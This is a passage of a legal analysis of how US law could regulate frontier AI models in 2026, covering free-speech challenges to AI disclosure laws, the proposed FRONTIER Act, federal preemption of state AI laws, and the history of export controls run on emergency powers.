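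This reading of *Bernstein* supports their view that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Thorlin (2026) is more cautious in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. He thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download.

As for outputs, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, without giving the model any rights of its own. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns images of clothed people into realistic nudes, could have tested this. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 27 July 2026, days before the law took effect with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited three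 months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the ruling, which offers little guidance on whether outputs are speech.

### X.AI v. Bonta

A second xAI case concerns what a government can make developers disclose. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, though not the data itself. The summary must include, among other things, the sources and approximate size of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

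Laws that compel speech can face three different tests, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what somebody says, and the government rarely passes it.
- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial government interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
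- The *Zauderer* test applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech. The requirement needs a reasonable connection to a substantial interest and must not be unduly burdensome. Most laws pass.

Jesus Bernal, a federal district judge in California, refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help the public compare models on the market. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has used mainly for misleading advertising. He thought it was too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

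xAI also claimed that the law would expose its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. That argument has some force for models released before California passed the law, since their developers had no warning. But Bernal found xAI's description of its secrets too general, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*.

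The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited recent rulings upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

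Even a clear win for California might not protect a frontier safety law. The Ninth Circuit has upheld a rule requiring shops to warn customers about phone radiation, but it blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more comfortable with disclosures about how a product works than with those that make a company criticise its own product or adopt the government's view.

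The court's November 2026 ruling on climate disclosures partly fits this pattern. California may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but the court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A developer's published opinion on whether its model could help cause a catastrophe looks more like the financial-risk report than like a list of datasets.

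The government could answer that a safety report describes the developer's own product, whereas the child-safety law made companies judge other people's speech. The difference is real, but the statute would be safer in court if Congress asked mainly for test results and incident reports.

### When an agency fills in the details

An argument that Congress delegated too much power would probably fail, because the Supreme Court kept its lenient test for delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would easily pass that test. The bill has private auditors assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. An auditor that finds an imminent danger can only refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who makes the decision. This limit helps answer a developer who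 might object that Congress cannot give government power to private firms.

The agency's rules are easier to challenge in court. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans through the normal public-comment process. A developer could argue that a requirement goes beyond the act or that the Under Secretary ignored an important objection. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would not defer to the Commerce Department on whether a requirement goes beyond the act.

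But the government would lose less if a court cancelled one of these rules, because the duties that Congress wrote into the act would survive. Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody challenges a rule and a 30% chance that the challenge succeeds, and that a successful challenge removes 20% of the regime. With these invented numbers, the legal challenge risk is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.20, or about 6%, compared with about 60% in the earlier example of a licensing rule based on an old statute.

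### Executive Order 14365 and state law

A statute can also displace state law, which an executive order cannot do alone. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. When Congress deregulated airlines, it used preemption to bar states from regulating their prices, routes and services, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* notes. Because an executive order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized, the law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies that they must keep following state AI laws unless a court invalidates them.

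Trump tried to get around this limit with Executive Order 14365, his December 2025 order against state AI laws. On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force that he had ordered. Its job was to challenge state laws that were illegal, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations, according to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The last ground is hard to use because there is little federal AI regulation for a state law to conflict with.

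The commerce argument relies on a doctrine that limits how much states can burden interstate trade, even where Congress has not legislated. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally do not violate this doctrine unless they purposely discriminate against outside businesses. Most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike.

Supporters of the order prefer *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a neutral law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Arizona rule in that case required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there, purely to help its growers. Bullock doubts that *Pike* would defeat a frontier safety law, because the Court distinguished Arizona's rule from safety legislation and judges are reluctant to second-guess a state's policy choices.

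The order also relied on three agencies:

- The Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a statement that federal law could override rules like Colorado's AI Act. States can object that the commission's consumer-protection law has traditionally worked alongside their own, and that such a large new power needs clear authorization.
- Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI. But its express preemption power concerns telecommunications services, and he did not explain how that covers AI models.
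- The Commerce Department's threatened cuts to states' broadband grants could affect more than $21 billion of a $42.45 billion programme, the estimated share for uses other than building networks.

Bullock considers the funding threat the most likely to change state policy, because a state that needs the money may give in before a court rules. Wealthy states like California can more easily refuse. The department would still have to show that Congress allowed it to attach this condition to the grants.

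Congress had also refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress later declined to put a similar ban in its annual defence bill. This weakens any claim that existing statutes give agencies the power to override those laws. The Justice Department can still sue over state laws that are unconstitutional for other reasons.

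The department did that in Colorado. xAI sued on 9 April 2026 over a state law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to guard against discrimination, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. That claim did not depend on preemption. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on 14 May, before any court ruled.

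The suits may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, but they did not show that the executive can displace state law. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still called it an open question whether the task force or the trade commission's theory would produce a ruling before Congress acted.

### Drafting for the courtroom

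Some of the remaining legal risk depends on how Congress writes the law. The table lists drafting choices that would reduce that risk and compares them with the FRONTIER Act as Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July 2026. The details come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

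| Drafting choice | How it helps in court | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Name frontier models and the power granted | Leaves little room to argue that Congress never gave the power | Yes: it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict them |
| Let an agency update the definition | Officials need not stretch outdated words to cover new models | Partly: the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them |
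| Include findings | Congress's findings support the law against a free-speech claim, and officials' findings give judges reasons to review | Partly: an emergency order needs a written finding, but none of the nine sections is devoted to findings by Congress |
| Set deadlines | An emergency measure cannot quietly become permanent | Yes: a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding |
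| Provide a route to court | Helps satisfy due process and the rules for permit systems that affect speech | Yes: a fast hearing where the Secretary bears the burden, then a federal court in Washington |
| Ask for facts more than opinions | Makes disclosure duties easier to defend | Partly: incident reports are mostly factual, but developers must also publish risk assessments |

The one-way threshold is a strange choice because the bill tells the Under Secretary to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take better algorithms into account. Better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model with less computing power, but the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. The limit does protect smaller developers from an agency that wants to expand its reach.

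The emergency power would have changed a dispute like the one over Anthropic's models in June. The Secretary could act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", and each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The bill does not require a licence to release a model, so a developer could go ahead unless the Secretary issued an order.

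Section 8 would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A President who used IEEPA or export controls for the same purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, and his power would be at what Justice Jackson called its "lowest ebb." Officials could try to avoid the limit by giving another reason, such as the risk from foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June.

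Another bipartisan bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such a law would make the legal authority clear, because it names both the power and the department that holds it.

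Its trigger is riskier than the FRONTIER Act's. A model can be capable of catastrophic harm for years without being about to cause any, so the department might be able to shut down every leading model at any time. To survive a due process claim, a power that broad would need a prompt hearing for the developer and firm limits on how long a shutdown lasts.

Congress had enacted neither bill by early December 2026. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a package of AI bills in December. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes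 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unpassed bills die when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

### What a statute costs

The first drawback of a statute is delay, which continues after Congress votes. If the President signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to issue its minimum requirements, and existing large developers would have until March 2028 to publish their safety plans. The Act sets 180-day deadlines for three rules, but none of them concerns emergency orders, so the power to issue those orders might be usable sooner.

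Public comment also takes time whenever the department wants to change its rules. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, likes the bill's use of competing auditors because the auditors can improve their methods without new legislation. But Fathom wants the government to be able to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

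Congress may also pass a weak compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought a June draft of the legislation did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the industry group NetChoice objected that the draft's audits could expose trade secrets.

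A weak federal law does more harm if it preempts state law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. If the federal duties proved too weak, states could not add stronger ones in those areas. In late September, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for federal AI rules that leave state laws in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Trahan's November revision moves in that direction by preserving state laws that are more protective, but developers would then lose much of the benefit of a single national rulebook.

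Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that if a badly drafted law loses in court, the precedent may make better laws harder to defend. An overreaching federal disclosure rule that is struck down could therefore make state safety laws harder to defend too.

Statutes are at least harder to undo than executive orders like 14110, because repeal takes both houses of Congress and normally the President. But Congress can also set a statute to expire. The June draft's transparency and auditing duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

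A President can also decline to enforce a law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day when developers break the reporting and auditing rules. But only the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, so the states could not halt a dangerous model if he refused to.

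## Can executive powers hold until Congress acts?

Executive powers can hold for decades if they continue a system Congress has already designed. Between 1983 and 2018, Presidents ran American export controls on emergency powers for roughly 27 of the 35 years, and no court struck the controls down. An AI regime would be harder to defend this way because Congress has not designed one. A short order about foreign access to a single model is much more likely to hold.

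### Export controls without an export law

Congress set up the modern export control system in 1949 and rewrote the law in 1969 and 1979. It made each version temporary so that it would have to review the controls regularly, as Judge Rogers (2003) explained in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce*. Congress often missed its own deadline. Each time, the President issued an emergency order telling the Commerce Department to keep enforcing the same regulations. Apart from a few gaps of a month or less, the law was out of force in these periods:

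| Gap | Emergency law the President used | How the gap ended |
|---|---|---|
| October 1976 to June 1977 | Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor | Congress renewed the export law |
| October to December 1983 | IEEPA | Congress briefly extended it |
| March 1984 to July 1985 | IEEPA | Congress amended and renewed it |
| 1990 to 1993 | IEEPA | Congress renewed it |
| August 1994 to November 2000 | IEEPA | Congress renewed it and backdated the renewal |
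| August 2001 to August 2018 | IEEPA | ECRA replaced it |

Congress was partly responsible for the emergency. In September 1983 the budget director, David Stockman (1983), told President Reagan in a memo that the president needed emergency powers because Congress had not finished renewing the law. In *Executive Order 12444*, Reagan (1983) then found that unrestricted foreign access to American technology was an unusual and extraordinary threat "in light of the expiration" of the law.

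The last and longest gap began when the law expired in August 2001. President George W. Bush had signed an order declaring an emergency three days earlier, and he and his successors renewed the emergency every year. When Congress passed ECRA on 13 August 2018, it included a transition clause that kept the existing regulations, orders and licences in force.

### What the courts allowed

The first important challenge came in *United States of America v. Spawr Optical Research, Inc.* (Choy, 1982), in which the owners of a family laser-mirror company appealed their convictions for exporting mirrors that ended up in Moscow. They had shipped some in February 1977, during a lapse in the export statute, after the Commerce Department refused them a licence. They argued that no real emergency existed, because President Ford had relied on emergencies that Truman had declared during the Korean War and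 Nixon had declared over a currency crisis.

The Ninth Circuit declined to decide whether the emergencies were real. It held that restricting strategic exports was rationally connected to preventing armed conflict, one of the purposes of Truman's declaration. The owners also argued that Congress had ended the controls by letting the law lapse. The court answered that Congress had deadlocked over a separate question, how to deal with foreign boycotts, and had approved of Presidents filling such gaps.

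Five years later, in *United States v. Mechanic* (Gee, 1987), another appeals court upheld two convictions from a period when the controls rested on IEEPA alone. The defendants had tried to send a microwave device to Zurich, but they mainly challenged a rule against attempted exports, so the case was not a strong test of IEEPA.

The government had more trouble when it wanted something other than control over exports. The lapsed law had kept licence applications secret, and in *Wisconsin Project* the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to let the Commerce Department keep withholding them. Judge Raymond Randolph dissented, writing that a President cannot turn an expired law into a statute "by the stroke of a pen". A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with Randolph in *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Commerce* (2013), a suit for records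 about exports of surveillance equipment.

The D.C. Circuit also found a limit to the government's power in *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (Griffith, 2010). The Commerce Department had fined a Macedonian company $126,000, and the lapsed law sent appeals of such penalties directly to the D.C. Circuit. The court said IEEPA might well let the President continue many of the old rules, but held that it did not let him give a court jurisdiction. The company had to start in a district court, where it could use the APA. ECRA has since taken APA review away from most exporters.

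A President who relied on IEEPA for AI would face the same limits. He could restrict some dealings with foreigners but could not create a special court for AI appeals or a new secrecy rule for safety reports.

### Why the tariffs failed

IEEPA authorizes the President to "prevent or prohibit" exports, which is what export controls do. To defend the tariffs, the government had to argue that the word "regulate" included a power to tax.

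Congress had also expected Presidents to use IEEPA for export controls. A House committee wrote in 1977 that if the export law lapsed, the President could use IEEPA to continue the regulations. In the tariff case, by contrast, Justice Jackson read the committee reports as evidence against the government. The emergency orders also preserved a policy that Congress had adopted in 1949 and renewed many times. In the tariff case, Trump chose the rates himself and avoided the limits in other trade laws.

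The Supreme Court never ruled on whether IEEPA could support the export controls, which weakens the precedent. The main appeals court decisions also came before *Loper Bright* and the recent major questions cases. A court today would probably still uphold the controls because the text is so clear, but it might rely less on what Congress seemed to expect.

By the same comparison, controls on sending model weights abroad resemble the old export controls, while licensing of domestic releases resembles the tariffs.

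### Can Congress approve an order afterwards?

Congress can cure a doubtful use of executive power by approving it later, most clearly by passing a new statute. Lawyers call this ratification. While two lawsuits over the secret licence applications were pending in 2000, Congress renewed the export law and backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, relied on that renewal when it ruled for the government.

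Congress intervened again after the 2013 ruling in California. In December 2014 it declared that the secrecy rule had been in effect since August 2001, according to a letter to the Ninth Circuit from the government's lawyer, John Koppel (2015). But the parties still disagreed about whether the new law applied retroactively. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2015), the Ninth Circuit cancelled the 2013 judgment and sent the question back to the lower court.

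Funding is weaker evidence of approval. In *Endo*, the government argued that Congress had approved the detention of loyal citizens by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Supreme Court replied that a spending law counts as approval only if it plainly shows that Congress meant to grant the precise power in dispute. Money for an AI testing centre would therefore be weak evidence that Congress had approved an order halting a model.

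The government's best precedent for acting when Congress is silent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To end the Iran hostage crisis, the United States agreed to suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company with a claim against Iran, sued to stop this.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs* (2025), the Supreme Court found no power in IEEPA's text to suspend lawsuits but upheld the suspension anyway. The Court reasoned that IEEPA's general "tenor" suggested that Congress accepted broad presidential action in such a crisis, and that Congress had long tolerated Presidents settling claims against foreign countries.

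This reasoning would give the President less support on AI, because presidents have no long history of halting AI models that Congress could have tolerated. Settling claims with a foreign government is also part of diplomacy, where the President has powers of his own, whereas the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce.

A judge should also hesitate to treat Congress's silence as approval when procedure makes it hard for Congress to object. Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule under which the remaining days of its session did not count as calendar days for resolutions against Trump's February emergencies, so members could no longer use the usual deadlines to force a vote.

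### A 90-day halt on one model

Suppose official tests show that a new American model can break into banks' payment systems with little help. Intelligence reports also show that hackers working for a foreign military are using it through false accounts. The President wants to take the model offline for 90 days.

The government should begin with the power whose statutory text fits best, because careful procedure cannot make up for missing authority. For foreign users, that power comes from ECRA, provided the Commerce Department first amends its regulations to count remote use of a model as an export.

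The government should ask the developer to suspend sales to Americans, because no existing power clearly lets it stop those sales. It might not have to ask, since the June 2026 order led Anthropic to take its models offline for everyone.

The order should cover one model and one hazard. A narrow order keeps the economic stakes low, which makes the major questions doctrine harder to invoke, and limits what the government loses if a court rules against it. The appeals court that upheld Nixon's import surcharge gave weight to such limits. The surcharge lasted less than five months, stayed within maximum rates that Congress had set in 1930 and directly addressed the balance-of-payments crisis. That reasoning could still matter after the tariff case.

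However, an order that singles out one company can look like favouritism or punishment. It should therefore name the model's ability that triggered it, and officials should test rival models for the same ability.

Officials should write their findings before they announce anything. They would need to describe the tests, connect the model to the foreign hackers and explain why closing suspicious accounts would not be enough. ECRA's exemption from the APA makes a thin record less risky, but a judge deciding whether to suspend the order will want to know how serious the threat is. Good findings would also help rebut a claim of retaliation.

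The developer should get the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, perhaps within 48 hours. *Ralls* suggests that due process may require both, and the developer might offer a quick fix. If an attack is already under way, officials could act first and hear from the developer within a week.

The halt should end after 90 days unless officials make new findings. An expiry date supports the claim that the order is an emergency measure, and it may make a judge more willing to leave the order in place. The company would still have time to go to court, since Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic 23 days after it was dated.

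Finally, the government should have a second legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes one for tariffs, section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the law at issue in *Algonquin*. The 2026 ruling against tariffs under IEEPA left that power in place.

A second legal basis helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the first. Both grounds for the June order, for example, required an export. IEEPA would be a better backup for ECRA because it covers transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, whether or not anyone exports anything. IEEPA's main weakness is the Berman Amendment, which might protect the model's answers as informational materials.

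If, for example, each ground has a 60% chance of being upheld and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they share a single flaw that decides the case, the chance is 40%, the same as with one ground alone. The drawback of adding IEEPA is that the developer could seek APA review of that part of the order, which makes the written findings more important.

An order with all six features would probably keep foreign users away from the model for the full 90 days, but a ban on sales to Americans would still probably fail at final judgment.

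### Would Congress still act?

A common objection to relying on executive powers is that Congress will stop trying to legislate if those powers work. The history of export controls supports this. At a 1977 hearing, Congressman Jonathan Bingham said the export law had expired so often partly because Presidents could fall back on the Trading with the Enemy Act. After 2001, members introduced at least ten bills to revive the law, and all had failed by mid-2013.

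Emergency measures also tend to last. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* reports that emergencies under IEEPA often continue for nearly a decade and that 39 of the 69 declared by January 2024 were still in force.

Supporters of interim orders can reply that a defeat in court may push Congress to act, as defeats over the secret licence applications did in 2000 and 2014. But the 2000 law kept the export statute in force for only nine more months, and the 2014 law covered only secrecy and expired after four years. When Congress finally passed ECRA, no court had struck down the controls themselves.

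After a defeat in court, the President can also turn to another existing power instead of Congress, as Trump did when he replaced many of his tariffs under section 122. A defeat over AI rules would put more pressure on Congress if no other power could do the same job. Domestic licensing comes closer to meeting that condition than export controls do.

A President who wants a statute could send Congress a bill on the day he signs the order, with a transition clause like ECRA's to keep the order in force under the new law. But 90 days is very little time to pass a major AI law, so he would probably have to choose between renewing the order and letting the model back online.
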